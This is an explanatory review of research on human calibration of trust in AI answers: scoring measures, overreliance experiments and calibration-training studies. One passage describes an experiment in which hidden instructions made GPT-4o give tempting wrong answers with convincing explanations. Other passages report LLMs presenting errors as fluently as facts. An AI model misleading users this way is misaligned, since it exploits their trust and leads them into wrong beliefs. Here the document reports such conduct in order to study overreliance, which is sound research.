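# Can people be trained to judge how far to trust AI outputs?

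## What does it mean to be well calibrated about an AI's answers?

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who gives a hundred statements an 80% chance of being true is well calibrated at that level of confidence if about 80 of them are true. The idea has a long history in weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950 that researchers still use. Psychologists have since measured calibration in doctors, football fans and students taking general knowledge quizzes.

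A person is well calibrated about an AI system when their confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chat assistants, make this hard because they can present an invention as fluently and confidently as a fact. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six LLM-generated citations to cases that did not exist.

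People misjudged how far to trust machines long before chatbots existed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the research back to the computer decision aids of the 1980s, whose users tended to follow advice even when it was clearly wrong. Operators elsewhere made the opposite mistake of disregarding information from their control systems, which contributed to accidents.

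### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Several users estimate how likely each answer is to be right. User A gives every answer 80%. User B gives 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 are right. User C gives every answer 95%.

C is overconfident, since C's confidence is higher than the share of answers that turn out right. A user who gave every answer 60% would be underconfident. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, since 57 out of 60 is 95% and 23 out of 40 is 57.5%. But A's confidence doesn't help tell which answers are right. B also has discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, which A lacks. Some papers call it resolution or sensitivity.

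*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination with a borrowed example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. Over a career the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but parents learn nothing from the predictions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI models, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

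A user can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. User D, for example, sorts the answers into the same two piles as B, but is 99% confident in the good pile and 90% confident in the doubtful one. D knows as much as B about where the errors are, and is far too confident about the doubtful pile.

### Putting numbers on it

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

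Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence a user gives to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. For A, each of the 80 right answers adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the 20 wrong ones adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. B scores about 0.126 and C about 0.18. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. At 95% confidence, a wrong answer adds 361 times as much as a right one.

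As Stone and Opel explain, the Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and the variability of the outcomes in one number, and the judge controls only the first two. In the example, the variability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for everyone, because they all judge the same 100 answers. Miscalibration adds to that figure and discrimination subtracts from it. C's overconfidence adds 0.0225, and B's discrimination subtracts 0.034. D discriminates as well as B, but D's overconfidence adds 0.043, for a score of 0.169. That is worse than the score of A, who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A change in people's Brier scores after training therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether their calibration or their discrimination changed.

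Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the calibration part. The researcher sorts the judgements into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

A and B both have an ECE of zero, while C has an ECE of 0.15. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is the same for a person who is 15 points too confident and a person who is 15 points too cautious. A second measure is needed to show the direction of the error. ECE also requires many judgements. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied it to people's confidence in LLM answers. Each participant judged 40 answers, which the researchers considered too few for individual scores,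 so they computed ECE for whole groups. Their caution is reasonable, because someone who is truly calibrated at 80% can easily miss by six points over 40 answers through luck alone, which is as large as some training effects a study might try to detect.

Researchers also compute ECE for AI models, by asking a model how confident it is in its own answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models this way and found that all eight were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that mixes text and images. Even the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, had an ECE of 0.108. More confident answers were generally more accurate, so the stated confidence was informative, but a user who simply adopted it would have been overconfident too.

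A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. B and D both reach 0.78. That would be a respectable result for a person, because in the published values that Yona and colleagues collected, older AI models' own confidence signals mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

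If each user has time to check 40 of the 100 answers against a reliable source, B checks the doubtful ones and finds 17 of the 20 errors. A has no reason to pick one answer over another, so A checks at random and can expect to find 8.

| User | Confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all | 0.160 | 0 | 0.50 | 8 (expected) |
| B | 95% for 60, 57.5% for 40 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.78 | 17 |
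| C | 95% for all | 0.183 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 8 (expected) |
| D | 99% for 60, 90% for 40 | 0.169 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 17 |

So judging how far to trust an AI's answers takes more than calibration. A is perfectly calibrated but still leaves 12 errors in the pile, while B leaves three.

The AUC column is hard to interpret on its own. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that comparing how well AI models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires considering how good the models are at the underlying task, because task ability determines how much information is available to the confidence judgement. Something similar should hold for people. A chemist will spot an AI's chemistry errors mostly by knowing chemistry. If trainees' AUC goes up after a course, they may have learned something about AI or just more of the subject.

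### When is an answer worth checking?

In practice nobody hands users a budget of exactly 40 checks. They have to decide, answer by answer, whether a check is worth the trouble. Let p be the user's confidence in the answer, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking. Then it makes sense to check when

(1 − p) × L > c

The left side is the expected loss from not checking the answer. Meteorologists use the same comparison to decide whether a forecast justifies a precaution.

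Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 30. B expects to lose 0.425 × 30 = 12.75 minutes on each doubtful answer left unchecked, so B checks all 40. For each answer at 95%, B expects to lose only 1.5 minutes, so B doesn't check those. B spends 200 minutes on checks and loses 90 to three uncaught errors, for a total of 290 minutes. A, at 80% confidence in every answer, expects to lose 6 minutes on each, so A checks all 100 and spends 500 minutes. C expects to lose 1.5 minutes on each answer, checks none, and loses 600 minutes to 20 errors.

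D also loses 600 minutes. At 90% confidence the expected loss is only 3 minutes, so D checks nothing either, despite having sorted the answers as well as B did. D's overconfidence was harmless when the number of checks was fixed at 40, but it removes the whole benefit of knowing where the errors are once D has to decide whether to check at all.

If L rises to 600 minutes, perhaps because the answers are going into a contract, the expected loss at 95% confidence is 30 minutes. A check takes only 5 minutes, so B should check everything. B's behaviour changes completely even though B's beliefs about the AI have not changed. Researchers therefore can't infer people's confidence from how often they check, or tell whether they checked too much or too little, without knowing what they stood to lose.

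The rule assumes that a check always catches the error and that fixing it takes no time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI, drops both assumptions. In that model, the chance of detecting an error depends on how much effort the worker puts into checking, and a worker who finds one has to redo the task. Suppose a check catches only half of all errors and each repair takes 10 minutes. In the 30-minute case, checking one of B's doubtful answers then saves 0.5 × 0.425 × (30 − 10) = 4.25 minutes on average, which is less than the 5 minutes the check takes. People who are poor at checking can therefore be right to check less, so "always verify" can be bad advice for them.

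People's reported habits look like a rough version of the rule. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an LLM tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error. Others went by whether an answer seemed strange, which relies heavily on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These are self-reports, and nobody observed whether the 38% really do always check.

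### Appropriate reliance, overreliance and automation bias

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. All three terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the system. If B accepted the 60 answers at 95% and rejected the other 40 without checking them, B would overrely 3 times and underrely 23 times. Someone who accepted all 100 would overrely 20 times and never underrely.

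Judging reliance by outcome is harsh, because B has excellent reasons to accept an answer at 95%, yet accepting it counts as overreliance if it turns out to be wrong. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) uses a more forgiving definition, under which people over-rely when they follow an AI despite evidence that it is unreliable, and under-rely when they reject a useful one despite credible evidence that it performs well. This seems closer to what a reasonable person could be blamed for. The outcome-based definition is much easier to score, however, since an experimenter who knows the right answers only has to count mistakes. But under that definition, even well-trained people can't reach zero overreliance unless they check every answer or can perfectly tell right answers from wrong ones.

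In one common set-up participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes:

- The participant was right, the AI is wrong, and the participant stays put (correct self-reliance).
- The participant was right, the AI is wrong, and the participant switches (over-reliance).
- The participant was wrong, the AI is right, and the participant switches (correct AI reliance).
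- The participant was wrong, the AI is right, and the participant stays put (incorrect self-reliance).

The design shows clearly what the advice changed. It is less useful for studying cases where the person and the AI are both wrong, or where the person asks the AI without first forming a view, as surely happens often in everyday chatbot use.

Few studies of trust in AI objectively measure whether people rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 papers among 729 search results that tested people and measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of the 22 used novices.

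Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching and judging for oneself. It is easily confused with overreliance, but it is only one possible cause of it. Ibrahim and colleagues list others, including complacency, interfaces with no friction, and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative. A user can also overrely without automation bias by thinking carefully, becoming 95% confident in an answer, and accepting it when it happens to be wrong.

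### What could training change?

"Judging how far to trust an AI" covers at least three different judgements, and a course that improves one may not change the others.

One part of calibration is knowing how good the AI is in general, and C has this wrong. If C learns that the AI is right about 80% of the time on questions like these, C's judgments become the same as A's. The Brier score drops from 0.18 to 0.16 and ECE drops to zero, but 40 random checks still find 8 errors. Published accuracy figures can help at this level, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) points out that they don't show how reliable an individual prediction is.

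Judging whether a particular answer is right is a separate skill, and the one A would need to match B. Li and Steyvers write that users can draw on the AI's confidence scores, its explanations, and their own mental model of how it behaves. Subject knowledge also helps, as it does for the chemist. Judging individual answers seems the hardest of the three to teach, because the right judgment varies from one answer to the next, whereas C only had to learn one number.

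Psychologists call a person's judgement of their own knowledge and performance metacognition. (AI researchers now use the word for models too. Yona and colleagues use it to mean a model's ability to be aware of its own uncertainty and act on it.) Judging an AI's answer is not strictly metacognition, since the answer is not the user's own, but self-knowledge helps the user decide whether to rely on it. On the doubtful questions, where the AI is right 57.5% of the time, a user who would get 70% right alone should prefer their own answers, but one who would get 40% right should not.

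In the models of reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues review, how much people rely on an AI depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. It seems worth splitting the judgement of the AI into a general part and an answer-by-answer part, as above, because performance feedback and outcome feedback may have different effects. Performance feedback shows people how their confidence compares with their accuracy overall, while outcome feedback tells them the right answer in each case.

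### Why trust ratings measure something else

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI, usually on a rating scale. These ratings are hard to use for judging calibration because a 5 out of 7 is not a probability, so it doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy.

Trust ratings are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust as an attitude from trusting behaviour and describes how they can differ. Some people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about the technology or see high risks in using it, while others say they distrust it but follow it anyway. In one cross-cultural preprint that the paper cites, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much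 in response to either. People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026), and those in a hurry may have little choice.

Irlenbusch argues that we cannot infer calibration just from whether people use an AI or accept its answers, and that we have to compare their behaviour with evidence of how trustworthy the system is. For example, User C accepts every answer in the 30-minute case, but so would a perfectly calibrated user of an AI that was right 95% of the time.

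People's beliefs about a system can become more accurate without changing their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an early example, which Bauhs and Cooke presented at a computing conference in 1994. Giving people information about an expert system, an early type of advice-giving program, helped to calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

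## How well calibrated are people who have had no training?

In most experiments, untrained people are too confident in AI answers and poor at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. The evidence for overconfidence is weaker, because several of the main experiments deliberately used an AI that was wrong far more often than people had reason to expect.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

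Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination directly. They showed 122 people questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, but didn't show it to participants.

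| Model and questions | Answers right | ECE, people | ECE, model | AUC, people | AUC, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 0.264 | 0.104 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 50% | 0.291 | 0.154 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People's AUCs of about 0.6 are only slightly better than chance. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide to which answers were doubtful on the same questions, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information to readers.

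The poor calibration on trivia may largely reflect the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence would be spread fairly evenly from low to high, which over-represents the questions that models find hard. GPT-4o got 85% of the wider trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who correctly believed that it gets 85% of trivia questions right would have overestimated it by 22 points. People also greatly overestimated PaLM2 on exam questions, but the choice of questions doesn't explain that, because PaLM2 got 51% right on the full set and 50% on the selection.

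Participants in the exam-question experiments also chose an answer themselves after seeing the LLM's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The LLMs' overall accuracy was around 50%, so participants had some sense of which answers were weak, but they couldn't replace them with better ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better calibrated about GPT-3.5's answers on it than people who rated it lower (ECE of 0.289 against 0.292). Most participants had little specialist knowledge, so we can't infer from this how a physicist would do on the physics questions.

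### What happens when the AI is wrong

Rating somebody else's answer is slightly artificial, because people more often have to decide how to answer a question of their own, or whether to answer it at all. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question, and some could consult an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

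In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the replication, which used prerecorded wrong answers so that the tool always responded, the figures were 44% and 3%. The drop was just as large in the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

Answering more questions did not get people more right answers. Across the experiments, when accuracy earned no money, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Many participants must therefore have accepted a wrong answer from the AI in place of a right one they already had or would have reached on their own.

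The experiments used questions that the AI gets wrong, so people can't have said "I don't know" less often because it had given them the right answer. But this also means the results can't be used to estimate how overconfident people are in ordinary use. Participants with AI reported an average confidence of about 76 out of 100, which would be reasonable for a chatbot that is right three times in four. Nobody told them the name of the model or that it gets these questions wrong. And since nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the AI were usually right.

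Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the two experiments where consulting the AI was optional, paid participants consulted it less, for instance on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. Across the three experiments, accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%, 11% to 16% and 7% to 14%. In two of the three, payment did not improve accuracy among people without AI, so it seems to have worked mainly by making people more willing to ignore the advice. Paid participants with AI still rarely declined to answer. Their largest increase in "I don't know" answers was from 2% to 8%, in an experiment where paid participants without AI gave that answer 41% of the time.

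Under that payment scheme, it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were about 74% confident on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. Judging by their average accuracy, they lost about 38 cents each over the six questions. Paid participants without AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. This looks much more like poor calibration than carelessness about what to do with a doubtful answer.

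Asking people how confident they are may change what they do. In the experiment that included a confidence question, unpaid participants without AI declined 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing. This would complicate research on calibration training, which can hardly avoid asking about confidence.

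### An AI that is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, with a short explanation either way.

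In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71% when the AI was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they distinguished only a little between right and wrong advice, following right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80%.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. That probably overstates how often people surrendered, because the AI's wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, and people without AI failed more than half the puzzles. Some people may have reached the same wrong answer on their own,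 or seen the AI confirm their first guess. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Since right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt, people with this very unreliable AI still scored slightly higher overall, at about 51%, than people without it.

Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. The table below compares average confidence with average accuracy in the two sets of experiments. The gaps are approximate because participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 but were not explicitly asked for a probability, and because some people's overconfidence can cancel out other people's underconfidence in a group average.

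| Experiment | Average confidence | Answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid, no AI | 30 | 28% | 2 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid, AI | 76 | 10% | 66 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, paid, no AI | 38 | 33% | 5 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, paid, AI | 74 | 17% | 57 |
| Shaw and Nave, no AI | 65 | 46% | 20 |
| Shaw and Nave, AI | 77 | about 51% | 26 |

On the film questions, people without AI were realistic about how little they knew, but access to the AI made people overconfident. On the puzzles, people were already badly overconfident without AI, and the AI made this only a little worse. The confidence figures are more informative than the size of the gaps, because people with AI ended up about equally confident in both experiments, although the AI was wrong nearly every time in one and about half the time in the other.

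The questions and participants differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But Shaw and Nave found something similar within their first experiment, where people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident at the end.

In their third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of having solved the puzzle. But average confidence was practically the same whether the AI had been set to be right or wrong, so the ratings carried little information about whether the AI had erred.

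In the same experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they became more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice. The experiment didn't test the money and the feedback separately, so we can't tell which caused the improvement.

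Both sets of experiments controlled what the AI would say, but Ren (2026), in *College Students' Metacognitive Awareness of Generative-AI Reliance*, used live conversations with ChatGPT in March and April 2026. The 342 students, all from one Chinese university, answered reasoning and information-evaluation questions. Those with AI access answered on their own first, consulted ChatGPT for up to three turns, and then answered again. They accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations and ended up more confident than students who had worked alone. When Ren added a short prompt to reflect before the final answer, acceptance of wrong advice fell to 40%. The 62% is lower than Shaw and Nave's 80%, perhaps because these students had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, though the tasks also differed.

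### Judging one's own work with AI

People who work with an AI also have to judge work that is partly their own and partly the AI's. Fernandes and colleagues studied this in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), which Koch (2026) summarises in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. In two experiments, 246 and 452 people solved logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, people using an LLM scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

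In such tests, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. According to Koch, that pattern flattened or disappeared among people using the LLM. If this finding holds up elsewhere, good performers would need training as well as those who do badly.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found the opposite error in an experiment with 704 people, in which participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. They underestimated their scores on average in all five groups, by 0.93 questions in the group that never had AI and by 0.53 in the group that had AI without any additional support. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants' confidence also separated their right responses from their wrong ones fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. The AUC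 figures exclude people who got everything right or everything wrong, for whom AUC is undefined.

That is noticeably better than the 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found when people judged an LLM's answers. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is plausible because people who answer a question themselves know whether they remembered the fact or guessed, while people reading an LLM's answer have only the text.

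### Why do people overestimate AI answers?

The best-supported explanation is that people treat fluent, detailed writing as a sign of accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues tested part of this with another 179 participants by varying the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

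This would be less of a problem if LLMs wrote long explanations only when they had good grounds for an answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why they don't. Developers train the models on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. An LLM also produces its text in order, so once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be an argument for that answer, even if the answer is wrong. Their experiments did not test either hypothesis.

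Fluent answers may also make people less likely to start checking. A person who struggles with a question normally takes the difficulty as a sign to slow down. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes from recent research that instant, fluent answers weaken this signal, especially for novices, so people accept answers they would otherwise have verified.

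Another explanation is that LLMs lack the cues by which people judge one another. A colleague who is guessing may hesitate, sound unsure, or suggest asking somebody else, but a chatbot's default reply usually has the same tone whether the model's internal confidence is high or low. People can use such cues, since in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants' confidence dropped clearly when an explanation began with "I am not sure". So the problem is probably more that people seldom get signs of doubt than that they ignore them. An AI's confident tone may also affect how confident people are in themselves. Koch describes an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed that way after the AI was gone.

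Marcoccia and colleagues propose that a ready answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. A search engine might turn up sources that disagree, which gives the user a reason to pause, whereas an LLM gives one decisive answer. A lower threshold can't fully explain the results, because people's average confidence also rose from 30 to 76, which means that what they believed had changed too. If only the threshold had moved, they would have answered more questions while remaining as unsure as before. The researchers say they can't yet separate the effects of trust in the AI, fluency, and a feeling that there is less to lose by committing to an answer.

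What a course should teach depends on why people trust chatbots too much. If they overestimate how accurate chatbots are, telling them the actual accuracy rate might be enough to correct them. But if fluent text stops them from noticing their own doubts, they could know the rate and still accept a wrong answer.

People can also trust AI too little. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

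### What about people who use AI every day?

It is hard to say how well these results describe regular users of 2026 models, because Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, and Shaw and Nave instructed theirs to fail. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People who followed these models' advice as readily as the participants followed Step 3.5 Flash's would have benefited on most questions.

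A user whose confidence has stayed at about 76% may be overconfident about an old model, well calibrated about a newer one, and underconfident about the best current models on easy questions. But better models don't necessarily make wrong answers easier to spot. As errors become rarer, users get less practice at recognising them, and the remaining errors may be the ones that look most like right answers.

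Everyday experience could help people learn where their chatbot tends to fail, but they often never find out that an answer was wrong. The students in Ren's study came closest to ordinary use, but they worked on set questions in a single session of about 43 minutes. None of the experiments described here settles whether everyday experience helps. That would take a study that follows regular users for weeks, records how confident they are in the answers to their own questions, and then checks those answers.

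## Can people be trained to judge their own confidence better?

Training can make overconfident people less confident, often within a few hours. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell which of their answers are wrong. Most studies predate chatbots and trained people to judge their own answers, usually to general knowledge questions, so they show what calibration training can do when no AI is involved.

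### One round of training

A round starts with a long quiz. For each question, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, trainees choose an answer and say how likely it is to be right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

The trainer then draws a calibration curve, using a procedure that Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips set out in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). The trainer groups the answers by stated confidence, works out what share of each group is right, and plots that share against the confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points all lie on the diagonal. An invented trainee who answers 200 questions might get these results:

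| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 60% | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 90% | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 100% | 30 | 25 | 83% |

This trainee is 74% confident on average and right 65% of the time. The last step is to adjust the confidence they report. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people who are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can start reporting 65% whenever they feel that way. They then take another quiz to see whether the new numbers are closer to how often they are right.

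If the trainee corrects every row of the table in this way and the pattern holds on the next quiz, ECE falls from 0.11 to zero. But AUC stays at 0.62, because the trainee still ranks the answers in the same order from most to least trusted.

The calibration curve is performance feedback. Outcome feedback would instead give the trainee the right answer to each question, such as that absinthe is a liqueur, and leave the trainee to notice any pattern. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reviews studies of outcome feedback with mixed results. The feedback sometimes improved calibration, but it could also push people from overconfidence into underconfidence. It could also make them more overconfident, because people who see the right answer tend to feel that they knew it all along.

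There is a theoretical reason to tell people the answers anyway. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people who know the outcomes of all earlier events should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose you are 80% sure that an AI knows a language you can't read, and it translates 50 sentences for you. All 50 translations will be right if it knows the language and wrong if it doesn't. You can reasonably be 80% confident in each translation, even though the share that turns out right will be 100% or zero. If you were told whether the first translation was right, you would know whether the rest were too.

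Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. This concern seems minor for quizzes on mixed topics, where mistakes are mostly unrelated, but it is more serious for AI answers, because a single weakness in a model can cause errors in many answers.

### Most of the learning comes from the first feedback

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. People learned a lot, but nearly all of it from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

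According to Stone and Opel, trainees in the longer experiment received a calibration graph and several scores, which the experimenter discussed with them for 5 to 10 minutes. Nobody told them the right answer to any question, so their improvement didn't come from memorising facts.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff report in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that the 12 trainees' overconfidence fell by about two-thirds, from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. But the trainees were only mildly overconfident to begin with, and about a third of the people whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. The people with AI access in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues were far more overconfident, so a course for people like them would have much more to correct.

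The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues suggest that trainees learned quickly because they were simply learning to adjust the numbers they reported. That adjustment should work on any quiz with the same answer format, but the researchers point out that the improvement failed to carry over even to some tasks where only the content changed. So putting the wrong number on a feeling can't be the whole problem.

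Part of the explanation may be that the right adjustment depends on how hard the questions are. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Someone who learns on a hard quiz to lower their confidence ratings by ten points will therefore judge their confidence less accurately on an easy quiz if their ratings there were already too low.

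### Were the trainees better judges, or just less confident?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 16 of their 24 trainees between three months and a year after the training. The test had 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. They compared the trainees with untrained people and with eight experts on probability judgement, including themselves. They excluded one trainee and one untrained person who misread the instructions.

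They also measured how sensitive people were to difficulty. If people get 80% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right, their confidence should be 20 points higher on the easy questions. The sensitivity ratio is the difference in confidence divided by the difference in accuracy, so 1 is ideal and 0 means people are equally confident on easy and hard questions.

| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score (lower is better) | Sensitivity to difficulty |
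|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (12) | +5.7 | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained (15) | −2.9 | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Experts (8) | −6.8 | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The training appeared at first to have lasted. The trainees had the best calibration score and claimed to be certain on 10% of answers, compared with 22% for untrained people. When they did claim certainty, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the untrained group.

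But the trainees were no more sensitive to difficulty than people without training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suspected that the trainees had done well only because the test happened to be about as hard as the quizzes they had trained on. They estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 63% right, and the untrained group on one where they got about 78% right. So the untrained group would probably have been better calibrated than the trained group on an easy enough test.

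The experts had read the research on overconfidence, and all eight were underconfident. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on the research programme that included this study, describes this as a technical correction, and Perceptronics thinks people can get nothing more from reading the literature. To become more sensitive, people would have to think differently about the questions. The experts did have the highest sensitivity ratio, which might suggest that sensitivity can be learned, but they also knew more of the answers, and nobody had tested them before they took up the subject.

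It is slightly surprising that reading had any effect, because in the research that Perceptronics reviewed, personal feedback helped but warning people about overconfidence, raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions did not. Perhaps the experts corrected themselves because they had spent years looking at other people's mistakes, whereas it is easy to assume that a one-line warning applies only to others.

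### Teaching the subject instead

Even if performance feedback doesn't improve discrimination, another kind of training might. Stone and Opel showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history and asked them for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides before training and another 100 afterwards. Half the slides were hard and half were easy.

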